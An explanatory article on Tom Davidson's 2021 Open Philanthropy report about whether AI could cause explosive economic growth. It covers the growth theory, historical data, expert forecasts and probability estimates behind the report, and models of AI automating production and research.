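# The 2021 report on AI and explosive economic growth, and its influence on the most-important-century argument and later takeoff models

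## What is explosive growth, and how do economists explain growth?

In writing on the economics of artificial intelligence, explosive growth means that the world economy grows by more than 30% a year. The present rate is about 3%, and even China averaged only 9.5% during four decades of catching up with richer countries. The definition comes from Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, which the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published in June 2021. Davidson asked whether AI able to do the work of people could cause such growth by 2100, and found it plausible but far from certain. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the organisation's leaders, had prompted the work and drew on it in his "most important century" essays. Davidson used its economics again in a 2023 framework for forecasting how quickly AI might advance. Economists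 had developed most of the underlying theory earlier, to explain why income per person in a country like the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years.

### Gross world product and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all the goods and services, such as phones and haircuts, that the world economy produces in a year, with each weighted by its price. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the same measure for a single country. Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), a plain-language companion piece, also defines GWP as the number of people in the world times their average income. The two definitions roughly agree because whatever one person spends on goods and services becomes somebody's income. GWP can double because the population doubles while average income stays the same, or because average income doubles while the population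 stays the same, and historically growth in both has contributed.

A quantity that grows by a constant fraction g each year doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 23 years at 3% growth and about 2.6 years at 30%. An economy growing at 3% a year becomes 19 times larger in a century; at 30%, the same increase takes a little over eleven years. Davidson notes that the spread of electricity through British and American factories and homes, which lasted from about 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. The path from the first commercial mobile phone in 1983, which cost $10,000 and had half an hour of talk time, to 3.5 billion smartphone users would have taken four years. The tenfold speedup is an average, so some fields, perhaps fundamental physics, might move no faster than today while others moved fast enough to compensate. Growth this fast would also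 not necessarily be good for people.

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, however high the rate. Growth is super-exponential if the rate rises over time, say from 1% one year to 2% the next and 3% the year after, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. It is sub-exponential if the rate falls. Anyone who forecasts explosive growth, such as a rise from 3% a year to 30%, has to explain what would make growth speed up.

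### Capital and its diminishing returns

Economists describe production with a formula that turns inputs into output. The most common one, the Cobb–Douglas production function, is

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Here Y is output (GDP or GWP), K is capital (machines, buildings, computers and other durable equipment), and L is labour (the hours people work). A is technology, defined broadly as everything that lets the same capital and labour produce more. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly output responds to capital. Economists usually estimate it from the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, which Davidson puts at about 40% based on recent data.

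Suppose α is 0.4 and an economy with one unit of capital produces 100 units of output. With the same workers and technology, a second unit of capital adds 32 units of output, a third adds 23, and a fourth adds 19. Economists call this pattern diminishing returns to capital, and Davidson illustrates it with laptops. Giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers whose productivity would gain most would raise world output. A second billion, handed out the same way, would still help somewhat. But after ten billion, another billion would make hardly any difference, because there are only so many people to use them.

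Diminishing returns also explain why saving and investing cannot keep an economy growing indefinitely when labour and technology are fixed. Investing in machines raises output, and some of the extra output can be invested in more machines. But machines wear out. Doubling the stock of capital doubles the amount that wears out each year, while output rises by only 32%, as does investment if the savings rate is fixed. Eventually, all investment goes to replacing old equipment, and growth stops.

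### Ideas and increasing returns

Technology escapes this limit because it is a "non-rival" input, meaning one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. If one factory adopts a new solar panel design, every other factory can adopt it too, whereas a machine or a worker can be in only one place at a time. The economist Paul Romer put this property at the centre of growth theory in his 1990 paper *Endogenous Technological Change*, part of the work that later won him a Nobel Prize. Romer also treated technology as partially excludable, meaning an inventor can keep others from using an idea to some extent, for instance with a patent. This partial control gives firms a reason to pay for research.

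Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, derives the consequence by asking how to double a factory's output. One sure way is to build an identical factory on identical land with identical workers. Nothing has to be invented again, because the new factory can use the same blueprints. Doubling all the rival inputs therefore doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale. If technology also improves, output more than doubles. In the formula above, doubling K and L doubles Y, and doubling A as well quadruples it. Economists say production has increasing returns when doubling every input, including technology, more than doubles output.

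Increasing returns make growth accelerate only if the inputs are accumulable, meaning that more output leads to more of them. Unlike land, capital is accumulable, because people invest part of what they produce. Labour is accumulable where extra food means more surviving children, but it stops being so where richer people choose smaller families. Technology is accumulable indirectly, if more output supports more people or machines that can look for ideas.

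In a simple model, capital is the only input, so output is Y = K^α, and people invest a fixed fraction s of output each year. If capital doesn't wear out, its growth rate is s·K^(α−1). As capital accumulates, this rate falls if α is below 1, stays constant if α equals 1, and rises if α is above 1. In the last case, growth is super-exponential. With several inputs that can be accumulated, the sum of their exponents determines which case applies. But if one of them is technology, new ideas may become so much harder to find that the difficulty cancels the increasing returns. Much of the later argument about AI is over whether the increasing returns or the difficulty of finding ideas is stronger.

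### Exogenous and endogenous models

Growth models differ in how many of their inputs are endogenous, meaning that the model's equations determine their future paths. The other inputs are exogenous, meaning that the economist chooses their paths separately. Capital is nearly always endogenous. In an exogenous growth model, such as the textbook Solow–Swan model, labour and technology are both exogenous.

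For most of the projections of GWP to 2100 that Davidson examined, forecasters took labour from United Nations population projections and assumed that technology would keep improving at roughly its average rate since 1900. They then calculated each year's capital from the previous year's capital and output, and each year's output from that year's capital, labour and technology. This method typically gives growth in income per person of between 1% and 3% a year. It is of little use for judging whether explosive growth could happen, because long-run growth in income per person depends only on the rate of technological progress, which the forecasters have already assumed.

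Endogenous growth models bring technology inside. They need an equation for where ideas come from, and the usual one is

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·R^λ

The left-hand side is the amount by which technology improves per year. R is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the number of new ideas, because some researchers are working on the same thing. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Earlier discoveries give researchers better tools, which raises φ, but researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, which lowers it.

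In Romer's original model, φ is exactly 1. Dividing both sides of the equation by A then gives a growth rate of θ·R^λ, so a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth. This result requires φ to be exactly 1. If φ were slightly higher, the same number of researchers would drive technology to infinity in a finite time, and if it were slightly lower, growth would fade towards zero. Davidson sees no reason why the usefulness of old ideas and the exhaustion of easy ones should balance so precisely. He compares it to expecting one tennis player's broken arm to cancel out the other's broken leg.

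The evidence also goes against φ being 1. If it were, technology should have improved faster and faster as the number of researchers rose. Jones's work with Nicholas Bloom and others shows that US productivity growth has instead been flat or falling while research effort has multiplied. The number of transistors on a computer chip grew by a steady 35% a year from the early 1970s, but by the end of the period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as at the start.

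### Why steady progress needs more and more researchers

Semi-endogenous growth models keep the ideas equation and let φ be anything below 1. Each further 1% improvement in technology then takes more research than the one before. Steady progress is still possible, but only if research effort keeps growing, and the equation gives the rate. Dividing by A, the growth rate of technology is θ·R^λ / A^(1−φ). For that to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. If research effort grows at rate n, the top grows at λn, and the bottom grows at (1−φ) times the growth rate of technology. Setting the two equal gives

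steady growth rate of technology = λn / (1−φ)

The name includes "semi" because n usually comes from outside the model. Research produces technology inside the model, but the long-run pace depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. The share of people who do research cannot rise above 100%, so that pace ultimately depends on population growth, which economists usually take as given.

For the United States, Jones roughly estimates φ at −2, with λ set at 1, so the steady growth rate of technology is one third of n. If the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, technology improves by 1% a year and doubles in about 70 years. If the number grows by 1% a year, technology improves by a third of a percent a year and takes more than 200 years to double. If the number of researchers stops growing, discoveries continue, but the growth rate of technology falls towards zero. If the population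 shrinks permanently, the equation implies that knowledge levels off at a finite amount, an outcome Jones has called the "empty planet".

How far φ lies below 1 is uncertain and varies widely by field. Jones puts 1−φ at about 3 for the American economy as a whole, around 0.2 for computer chips, and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

One objection to this account is that incomes in rich countries kept rising at much the same pace during the twentieth century even though population growth slowed. Jones answers that other sources of growth made up the difference. American income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year since the 1950s. He attributes about 0.7 percentage points of that to the rising share of people in research, 0.5 to longer schooling, 0.3 to a better match between people and jobs as barriers against women and Black Americans fell, and 0.2 to a larger share of the population in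 work. Population growth accounts for only 0.3. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and some of the components are little more than informed guesses. But every source except population growth has a limit (years of schooling, for example, cannot keep rising forever), and once those limits are reached only the 0.3 remains. Growth in US research employment has already slowed, from 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.1% between 2003 and 2018. Davidson considers semi-endogenous models the best available explanation of modern growth, so he thinks a slowdown this century is likely unless AI raises growth.

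### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs to production are substitutes if enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. They are complements if production needs both. In that case the scarcer input, called a bottleneck, limits output however plentiful the other becomes.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes, below 1 for complements, and exactly 1 in the Cobb–Douglas function. If an economy weights capital and labour equally and the same workers get 100 times as much capital, output rises about thirtyfold with an elasticity of 2 and tenfold with an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of one half, output does not quite double, and no further amount of capital can take it past double. The output from the ten billion laptops was limited in this way, and the limit would disappear if machines could also do the work of the people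 who use them.

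## Why did Open Philanthropy ask the question, and what did the 2021 report conclude?

Open Philanthropy recommended more than $200 million in grants in 2019 and more than $400 million in 2021, for purposes as different as malaria nets and research on the risks of advanced AI. How it divided the money depended partly on beliefs that many people would dispute. In 2019 it began building a research team to examine those beliefs, and called the work "worldview investigations".

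In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky wrote that the team's job was to identify debatable views that played a key role in the choice of causes, study the arguments for and against them, and write up those arguments so that outsiders could criticise them. His example was the view that "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, had a non-trivial chance of arriving by 2036.

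Two of Open Philanthropy's funding decisions depended on such views. It had to divide its money between "long-termist" giving, which aims to improve civilisation's distant future, and "near-termist" giving, such as support for health charities. It also had to choose among long-termist causes. Karnofsky called the investigations crucial to both decisions. At the time, the organisation thought it reasonably likely that more than half of its capital would go to long-termist work. No more specific connection to grants is documented, and the annual reviews for 2019, 2020 and 2021 do not link any particular grant to one of the AI reports. In a 2024 guide to its staff's writings on AI, Open Philanthropy said that it had no institutional view on the subject and that its staff and grantees often disagreed.

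The investigations went slowly, because the questions drew on several academic fields without fitting the methods of any one of them. The team therefore dropped its other topics to concentrate on whether transformative AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades, and hired Davidson to help. Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, listed the first results:

- Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power it takes to match the human brain.
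- Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used such estimates to forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI.
- Davidson's report on "semi-informative priors" ignored the technical details of AI and drew on the record of earlier technologies, which gave a chance of about 20% that human-level AI would arrive by 2100.
- David Roodman modelled the growth of the world economy since 10,000 BCE.

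A year later, in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger included Davidson's report on explosive growth among the team's new work.

### A forecast that economics might have ruled out

Cotra needed a measurable version of "as important as the Industrial Revolution". In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined this as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, which at present rates means GWP growth of roughly 20–30% a year. She put the probability of such AI at about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100.

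Davidson thought these probabilities were high for a claim that sounds extraordinary, and economic forecasting was an obvious place to look for a reason to reject them. If economists had strong grounds for expecting growth of about 3% a year until 2100, AI that raised growth to 20% or 30% could not arrive before then, whatever the trends in computing suggested. Karnofsky prompted Davidson to find out whether they did. In his companion post, Davidson gave another reason for asking, which was that larger and earlier effects from AI would strengthen the case for spending on AI risk rather than other causes.

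Strong economic evidence for slow growth would have refuted Cotra's forecast, but finding no such evidence would not confirm it. The 80% figure would still depend on her estimates of how much computing power AI needs and when developers could pay for it.

### Two readings of economic history

The historical record supports two quite different expectations about growth. The first, which Davidson calls the "standard story", is based on income per person at the economic frontier, the countries with the most advanced technology and the highest incomes. Economists usually use the United States to represent the frontier. Its income per person has grown steadily at about 2% a year, with no sign of acceleration and perhaps some recent slowing. Extending this trend to 2100, with a little added for population growth and for poorer countries catching up, gives a world economy that grows at about its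 present pace. Davidson used the label broadly, to include forecasts that growth would slow considerably and forecasts that it would rise to 4%.

The "explosive growth story" is based on gross world product over the past 10,000 years. In the data Davidson used, annual growth first passed 0.03% in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. If the pattern continued, growth would reach 30% within a few decades. But the early figures are very uncertain, and researchers dispute whether growth accelerated throughout the period or mainly around the Industrial Revolution.

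The two stories can both be true of the past, since growth can speed up over millennia and still hold steady for the last 150 years. They differ over which stretch of history is the better guide to the future. Davidson gave more weight to the standard story for the near future because its data are newer and better, but the further ahead he looked, the more weight he gave to the longer series. Based on the two trends alone, he would not have ruled out explosive growth by 2100, but he would not have confidently expected it either.

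### What professional forecasters expected

Economists who project growth to 2100 work almost entirely within the standard story. Some use statistical models in which growth fluctuates around a fixed long-run average. Two such projections that Davidson examined gave average growth of about 2% a year with a standard deviation of 1%, which puts 30% growth more than 25 standard deviations from the mean. This gap follows from the models' design, so it isn't strong evidence against explosive growth. A model that assumes a fixed long-run average would produce one even if its data showed growth speeding up.

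A survey of experts is more informative, because experts can allow for events that a formula leaves out. The most thorough survey Davidson found was by Christensen and colleagues in 2018. Economists nominated by their peers gave percentile estimates for the average annual growth of world income per person up to 2100. Their combined mean was 2.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.1%, and each economist gave at least a 90% chance that the average would stay below 5%.

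An average over many decades could in principle hide a late explosion, but this one would not hide much. Seventy years of growth at 2% followed by ten years at 30% works out at about 5% a year overall. Experts who thought such an ending had a substantially better than one-in-ten chance should therefore have given higher answers. Davidson concluded that they probably put the chance of explosive growth below 1%, and called the survey the most compelling evidence that the standard story had to offer. He also gave three reasons for caution:

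- Forecasting growth to 2100 is hardly anyone's speciality. The participants rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average, on a scale where 5 meant someone who had studied the subject without specialising in it.
- The organisers showed them growth rates for 1900–2000 and asked a warm-up question about recent American growth. They supplied nothing about the longer acceleration, or about advanced AI as a possible cause of faster growth.
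- The questions did not mention explosive growth, and the format gave participants no way to comment on outcomes they considered less than 10% likely.

The last point weakens the "below 1%" figure in particular. That figure comes from fitting a bell curve to answers between the 10th and 90th percentiles, which are weak evidence of what an expert believes outside that range. The answers do show that none of these economists considered explosive growth likely. The survey did not collect their reasons, and Davidson suggested further research into why experts rule out explosive growth.

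### Roodman's model of the last 12,000 years

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) gave the most careful quantitative statement of the explosive growth story. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had taken a similar approach, fitting a curve to two thousand years of world population and extending it until it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They evidently chose the date as a joke, and population growth peaked in 1968 and then halved. Roodman instead used gross world product (GWP), as a better measure of humanity's capacity to innovate. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (four million people, each living on a subsistence income of $400 a year) to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

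Leaving aside randomness and a negligible constant, the model is

growth rate of GWP = s·Y^B

where Y is GWP and s is a constant. The exponent B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is exponential, and if B is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Roodman's data give a B of about 0.55, so each doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by about 46%, and the next doubling takes only about two thirds as long.

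If each doubling of output takes a fixed proportion less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into a limited time. When the growth rate is g, output becomes infinite 1/(B·g) years later. Davidson reports that the model's median growth rate for 2020 was 7.1%, which leaves about 26 years.

Roodman then added random shocks, to represent events such as plagues, wars and the fall of Rome, and simulated 10,000 possible paths. Almost every path reached infinite output, at a median date of 2047, though he had hoped the shocks would make this merely possible. The median first year of explosive growth, when growth passes 30%, is 2043, and the model gives an 80% chance that it falls between 2034 and 2065.

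The equation fits the data well and also has a basis in economic theory. Roodman showed that it is a special case of the Solow–Swan model if people can invest output in labour and technology just as they invest it in capital. In his example, an economy starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. If labour, capital, skills and technology all double over a generation, output quadruples. Investment is then four times as large, which triples every input in the next generation and raises output ninefold, from 4 to 36.

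He also tested the model against history by fitting it to the data up to a given date and simulating the next data point. When he fitted it to data through 1700, actual output in 1820 lay at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, while all four since 1990 were unusually low. If the model were right, the percentiles would be scattered evenly. Their clustering suggests that nineteenth-century growth broke with the earlier pattern, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the pattern implies.

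Roodman took the equation's prediction of infinite output as a sign that it stops being accurate beyond a certain range, partly because real innovations take time to spread. In a version where growth used up natural resources, the economy took off and then collapsed. He concluded that the human economy is unstable over the long run and could spike or plunge. He thought AI was the most plausible cause of another economic explosion if the old pattern continued.

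### Why Davidson did not take the forecast at face value

Davidson's main objection was that models like Roodman's assume that more output leads to more people. In richer countries this stopped being true around 1880, when families began to shrink. If this assumption is why the models fail, they should overestimate growth after the change, and they do overestimate both world growth since 1960 and frontier growth since 1900.

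Davidson therefore thought the forecast should be trusted only if AI systems can replace human workers, because an economy could then turn extra output into extra labour again. In his companion post, he says that AI would have to be able to replace people in most jobs, including cutting-edge scientific research, starting businesses, and running and upgrading factories.

Even for someone willing to extrapolate from past growth, 2043 is probably too early. The model treats the slow growth of recent decades as temporary bad luck, so it forecasts an immediate jump to 7.1% growth, about twice the actual rate. If the same formula starts from 3%, output becomes infinite in about 60 years instead of 26. Davidson built a simpler model that starts from actual recent growth. It measures how the growth rate changed each time GWP rose by 60% in the past, then draws future changes at random from that list,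 favouring recent ones. Its median date for explosive growth is 2093, with a 10% chance by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never happens. He thought this model somewhat too cautious, since a single slow period permanently lowers its forecasts. However, neither model corrects for the change in family size.

The early date also depends on the old and uncertain data. When Davidson refitted Roodman's model to figures from 1800 onwards, the median moved from 2043 to 2213. The long record is therefore weak evidence about timing. Davidson uses it mainly to support the idea that growth can accelerate when an economy can produce more workers.

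### How the probabilities were built

Davidson concluded that the probability of explosive growth by 2100 is more than 10%. He gave more than a 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, and more than a one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows if it does. Multiplied together, these give the 10% figure. He offered these numbers as lower bounds, and his central estimates were higher. In the companion post, he put explosive growth at about 25% and stagnation, in which the world economy takes around 50 years to double, at about 40%. In an appendix to the full report, he put explosive growth at about 30% and warned that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%.

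The appendix shows where the larger number comes from. Davidson asked how likely it was that developers would build a "virtual worker", meaning AI able to do any job that a top-quality human could do remotely, by 2080. He chose 2080 to leave a couple of decades for growth to build up. He then took a weighted average of three sources:

| Source | Weight | Probability by 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's framework, with Davidson's adjustments | 70% | 50% |
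| Surveys of AI experts | 15% | 45% |
| His own semi-informative priors | 15% | 15% |

The average is 44%, which he rounded to 45%. If virtual workers arrived, he thought it 80% likely that they would push the economy towards explosive growth, and 75% likely that no unforeseen bottleneck would then prevent it. Multiplying the two gives 60%, and 60% of 45% is 27%. A small allowance for other causes, such as computer emulations of human brains, brings the total to nearly 30%.

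Most of the 40% probability of stagnation comes from futures without such AI. Davidson gave growth a 65% chance of slowing in those futures, largely because of the semi-endogenous models.

Several of these inputs are judgements based on little research. Davidson wrote that he had done very little work on bottlenecks, and in the main text he said only that the chance of one preventing 30% growth was less than 50%. If he had put the chance of a bottleneck at 50% instead of 25%, his estimate of the chance of explosive growth would have been about 19% instead of about 28%.

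Most of the 45% comes from Cotra's framework, so citing the final figure as independent evidence for her forecast would be circular. The report's own contribution is the 60%, the chance of explosive growth once AI can replace workers. Davidson used a 50% chance of AI of this kind by 2080, lower than Cotra's best guess of about 70%. His 30% for explosive growth by 2100 is also far below her 80% for transformative AI, although both terms refer to growth about ten times faster than today's.

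The report answered Karnofsky's question without endorsing the forecast that had prompted it. Davidson found that economic considerations "don't provide a good reason to dismiss the possibility" of transformative AI this century, because some credible growth models allow explosive growth. For a prediction of explosive growth to hold, those models would also have to be right about an economy unlike any in the data, AI would have to replace workers across most of the economy, and no bottleneck could prevent the growth.

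He acknowledged that good evidence for choosing between growth models is hard to find, and argued that this counts against confident sceptics. Someone who rules out explosive growth has to reject every theory on which it is plausible, which is hard to justify if they doubt that anyone understands growth. The same doubt should also make people less confident that explosive growth will come.

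## How could AI restart the loop between output and ideas?

Davidson gave explosive growth a 60% chance once AI can replace workers. That estimate depends largely on one explanation of economic history, in which more output led to more people and more people led to more ideas, so growth accelerated for thousands of years. Growth stopped accelerating when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restart the loop, because an economy with more to invest could build more AI workers, which could produce more ideas.

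### From more people to richer people

In his companion post, Davidson imagines that every 100 new ideas, such as better farming techniques or customs that prevent disease, allow the population to double. A small ancient population takes 3,000 years to think of 100 ideas. As the population grows, the next 100 ideas take 1,000 years and a later 100 take only 300, so each doubling comes sooner than the last.

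The economist Michael Kremer built a model of this kind in 1993 and looked for evidence in five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their ranking by technology in 1500 CE exactly matched their ranking by initial population. Two random rankings of five regions would match one time in 120. But Davidson notes that Eurasia may also have started with more plants and animals suitable for farming, which could explain part of the ranking.

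Most papers on very long-run growth instead emphasise a single structural change around the Industrial Revolution. In one such model, technology eventually becomes good enough for firms to profit from methods that use little land, and growth moves to a higher rate. If this is the main reason growth rose, history gives less reason to expect AI to raise it again. Davidson thought both mechanisms mattered, but that the ancient data were too poor to show how much each contributed.

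From about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children even as their incomes rose, a change called the demographic transition. Two models from around 2000 explain it through parents' choices. In Charles Jones's model, population growth at first rises with income, because fewer people die young and parents can spend more time on children. Later, wages become so high that people choose to work more and have fewer children. In Oded Galor and David Weil's model, fast technical progress makes schooling more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate them better.

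The world's population kept growing after 1880, and the number of researchers grew even faster, but extra output no longer sped up population growth. Ideas now made people richer instead of more numerous, and growth in the leading economies settled at a roughly constant rate.

Davidson's "AI robots" scenario would restore the old link. He imagines machines that can do any task a human worker can, at lower cost, so the total labour supply is the number of people plus the number of AI workers. Firms can use output to build AI workers, as they do to build other equipment. In both models of parents' choices, the time it takes to raise a child would limit population growth even if people wanted large families, but this limit doesn't apply to AI workers.

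| Period | What new ideas lead to | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | More output, then more people | Accelerates |
| About 1880 to the present | More output, then richer people | Roughly constant |
| If AI can replace workers | More output, then more AI workers | Accelerates |

The comparison with the past doesn't show that the restored loop would be strong enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. That depends on whether machines take over production, research, or both.

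### If machines take over production

Suppose machines, including AI workers, can do every job involved in making goods and services. Labour then drops out of the production function, which becomes

Y = A·K

Here A is the amount of output that one unit of capital produces in a year. If people invest a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year, capital grows by sY − δK. Dividing by K gives its growth rate:

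growth rate of capital = sA − δ

Capital no longer has diminishing returns, because extra machines don't have to share a fixed number of workers. The economy grows at a constant rate if technology stays the same, and growth accelerates whenever technology improves.

For example, suppose s is 25%, δ is 5% and A is 0.32, so that $100 of capital produces $32 of output a year. Capital then grows at 8% − 5% = 3% a year. For capital to grow at 30%, A must reach 1.4, about 4.4 times its starting value, which takes about 74 years if technology improves by 2% a year. Because A is also rising, output grows two percentage points faster than capital and reaches 30% growth about three years earlier. If people invested half of output instead of a quarter, capital growth would start at 11% and reach 30% in about 40 years.

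Growth can accelerate even without the steady technical progress assumed in the example. Trammell (2023), in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, a review commissioned by The Unjournal, considers an economy in which people still do all the research and their number stays constant. Technology then improves at a falling percentage rate, but because A keeps rising, so does output growth.

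Growth keeps accelerating only if doubling the machines doubles output. If production also needs something people cannot make more of, such as land, growth becomes faster but doesn't keep accelerating. Davidson shows this with a version of economist Robin Hanson's 2001 model in which technology improves only the machines. If capital has an exponent of 0.4, labour 0.5 and land 0.1, output grows at two thirds of the rate at which the machines improve. If machines take over all the labour, capital's exponent becomes 0.9 and output grows nine times as fast as the machines improve. With machines that improve by 2% a year, growth would jump from 1.3% to 18% and stay there. Hanson's own version treats computers separately and assumes their productivity doubles every two years, which raises growth from 4.3% to 45%.

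### If machines take over research

Now suppose that people still work in production, so Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), while AI does all the research. The economy spends a fixed fraction of output on this research, so research effort R grows as fast as output. Ideas follow the same equation as before, dA/dt = θ·A^φ·R^λ, so technology grows at the rate θ·R^λ / A^(1−φ). This rate rises if R^λ grows faster than A^(1−φ).

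Better technology raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more capital, which raises output again. With a constant number of workers, the long-run result is that output grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Research effort grows equally fast, so the top of the fraction grows λ/(1−α) times as fast as technology. The bottom grows 1−φ times as fast. Growth therefore accelerates if

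λ/(1−α) > 1−φ

This is a special case of a condition in Davidson's appendix. Trammell later found an error in the proof of the general condition and supplied a corrected proof.

With α at 0.4 and λ at 1, the left-hand side is 1.67. Davidson collected several estimates of φ to compare with it:

| What the estimate covers | φ | 1−φ | Does growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 20th century | −2.1 | 3.1 | No |
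| Population and incomes over 10,000 years | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Computer hardware | 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Machine-learning software | 0.85 | 0.15 | Yes |

The American estimate, from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is the most relevant to a modern economy as a whole. It implies that 1% more research effort improves technology by about a third of a percent, well below the minimum of 0.6% needed for acceleration. If the population grew by 1% a year, automating research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from about 0.3% to 0.7% a year, far short of a tenfold increase. However, Bloom and colleagues counted only human labour as an input to research, so their estimate of φ might have been different if they had included machines.

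The condition is even stricter if capital cannot make up for a shortage of workers in production. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones consider an economy that makes goods with only labour and ideas, which amounts to setting α to zero. With λ at 1, growth then accelerates only if φ is above zero, and it slows if φ is below zero, even though machines do all the research.

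Davidson still expected full automation of research to lead to explosive growth. His main reason was that working out how to automate a task is itself research, so AI researchers would probably find ways to automate production too. The growth equations do not imply this prediction. He also pointed out that φ appears to be above zero for chips and AI software, the fields that determine how cheaply an economy can add AI workers.

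### If machines take over both

With machines in both production and research, the two equations become

Y = A·K and dA/dt = θ·A^φ·K^λ

The exponent on capital in production is now 1, so λ/(1−α) is infinitely large and exceeds 1−φ however quickly ideas get harder to find.

The equations also show why. If capital doesn't wear out, it grows at the rate sA. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that K^λ eventually grows in proportion to A^(2−φ). The growth rate of technology is θ·K^λ / A^(1−φ), so it becomes proportional to A^(2−φ) / A^(1−φ) = A. Doubling technology therefore doubles its growth rate, whatever the value of φ. A lower φ slows the process but cannot stop it. Because the growth rate keeps rising in proportion to A, output in the model reaches infinity in a finite time.

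Trammell stated this result in his review and noted that it follows from an example in the chapter by Aghion and colleagues, who neither quite stated nor emphasised it.

Growth still accelerates if land plays a modest role. If land has an exponent of 0.1 in both production and research, and machines supply everything else, Davidson's condition for acceleration is that 0.9/0.1 = 9 exceeds 1−φ. On the American estimate, 1−φ is 3.1, so the condition is easily met.

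The same calculation gives a threshold for partial automation. If capital has the same exponent in production and research, that exponent must exceed about three quarters for growth to accelerate. At today's value of 40%, the left-hand side is only 0.67. Davidson thought capital's share was unlikely to pass the threshold within a couple of decades on current trends, but could by 2100. He gave the threshold limited weight because it depends on the Cobb–Douglas function, which fixes the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 1.

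### Does AI have to replace people completely?

Many growth models require only that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor be above 1. People can remain useful in every job, as long as enough capital could make up for having fewer of them.

Suppose the elasticity is 2, the economy weights capital and labour equally, and it starts with one unit of each. If the number of workers stays fixed, increasing capital ten-thousand-fold raises output about 2,550-fold. Workers then contribute very little, and output is close to A times a quarter of the capital stock. The economy behaves almost as if Y = A·K, although nobody has invented a machine that can fully replace a person.

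The elasticity can differ between production and research, and Davidson's appendix gives a condition for each combination:

| Where the elasticity is above 1 | Condition for accelerating growth | Does it hold if φ is −2.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | φ above 1 | No |
| Production only | Doubling capital and labour doubles output, and technology improves | Yes |
| Research only | φ above 0 | No |
| Both | 9 > 1−φ, if land has an exponent of 0.1 | Yes |

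In *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of the literature, Trammell and Korinek similarly find that making it easier for capital to replace labour typically speeds up growth and lowers the share of income that goes to workers.

Aghion and colleagues give a reason to think the elasticity in research is below 1 today. If it were higher, an economy could do research without researchers, and ordinary investment would be enough to produce explosive growth under fairly general conditions. Davidson's argument is therefore about whether AI could raise the elasticity. He also thought a single elasticity for the whole economy was too crude, because machines can replace people much more easily in some tasks than in others.

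### A model of individual tasks

Aghion and colleagues deal with this problem by dividing production into many tasks. Machines do a fraction β of them and people do the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so the economy needs all of them and doing one task extremely well cannot make up for doing another badly. With an elasticity of one half, output is

Y = A / [β²/K + (1−β)²/L]

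As capital accumulates, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and output approaches a ceiling of A·L/(1−β)². The ceiling is 4·A·L if machines do half the tasks and 16·A·L if they do three quarters. Moving from half to three quarters therefore lets output quadruple, and growth is faster while this happens. But once output nears the new ceiling, growth returns to the rate set by technology and the number of workers, so automating a fixed set of tasks, however valuable, speeds up growth only temporarily.

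Growth stays higher only if automation continues. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks every year, the ceiling rises by about 2% a year. Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy that grew by 2% a year through automation alone. Machines came to do almost everything, but capital's share of income levelled off at about a third, and people earned the rest from an ever-smaller fraction of the tasks. Capital's share stopped rising because machine-made goods became very cheap and people spent a smaller share of their income on them, as they have with food since farming was mechanised.

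The simulation shows how two centuries of automation could have coincided with steady growth. Trammell called this explanation of past growth a powerful argument for expecting AI to continue that pattern in the foreseeable future. To raise growth permanently, AI would have to speed up automation. In this example, the ceiling would rise by 30% a year only if machines took over about 12% of the remaining tasks each year.

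Capital must also accumulate fast enough to do the newly automated work. Output growth cannot stay above sA − δ, which was only 3% at the start of the earlier example. So even very fast automation would not produce explosive growth unless machines also became more productive or people invested much more.

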